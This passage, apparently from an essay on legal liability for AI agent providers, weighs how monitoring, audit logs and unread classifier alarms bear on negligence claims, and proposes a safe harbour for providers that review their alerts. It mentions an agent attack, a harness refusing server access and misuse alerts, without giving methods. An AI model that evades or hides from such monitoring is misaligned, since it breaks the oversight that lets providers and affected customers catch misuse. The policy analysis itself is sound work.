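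Still, failing to monitor agents is a poor defence against a negligence claim, because negligence covers what a company should have known as well as what it did know. Bonta accuses OpenAI both of testing a product it knew to be dangerous and of failing to monitor it properly. OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. Monitoring even less might have weakened the first accusation but would have strengthened the second. The Commission's questions about monitoring suggest that European regulators won't readily accept ignorance as an excuse either.

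Records can also help the company that keeps them. The NTIA, a US government agency that advises on technology policy, noted that information about AI systems can help people bring cases, but can also help developers and deployers show that they followed a defensible process. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) makes the broader claim that transparency reduces the exposure of responsible developers. This is plausible for a company with a good record, though a careless company's logs will mostly help its opponents. Melcher, Culp and Harned, in *Building Responsible AI Agents*, advise companies that build agents to include audit logs and document how they tried to comply with the law, because future disputes may depend on these records. If the payment company sued the security firm, a log showing that the harness had refused every earlier attempt to reach its server would be valuable evidence of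 care.

The worry is more justified when a provider's software raises an alarm that nobody has read. Most alarms may be false, so a court that treated every alarm as knowledge would give the provider a reason to make its classifier less sensitive. The court would do better to ask whether the provider reviewed alarms reasonably quickly and acted on the serious ones. A provider that left a clear warning about the firm unread for a week should have to explain why.

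The new arrangements for zero retention complicate this because the customer gets the full alert. A bank that learns its key is being misused can no longer say it was unaware, so it takes on more responsibility. OpenAI could not claim to know nothing either, because it still gets the outline of each alert. If the firm ignored an alert about its own agent, Anthropic could argue that its staff did not know about the attack, while the payment company would reply that Anthropic's software had detected it.

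Congress could settle the matter by legislating that monitoring alone does not make a provider liable, while leaving it liable for ignoring a clear warning. The protection should apply only if the provider reviews its alerts. Otherwise a provider could install a classifier, never read the alerts, and still be protected.
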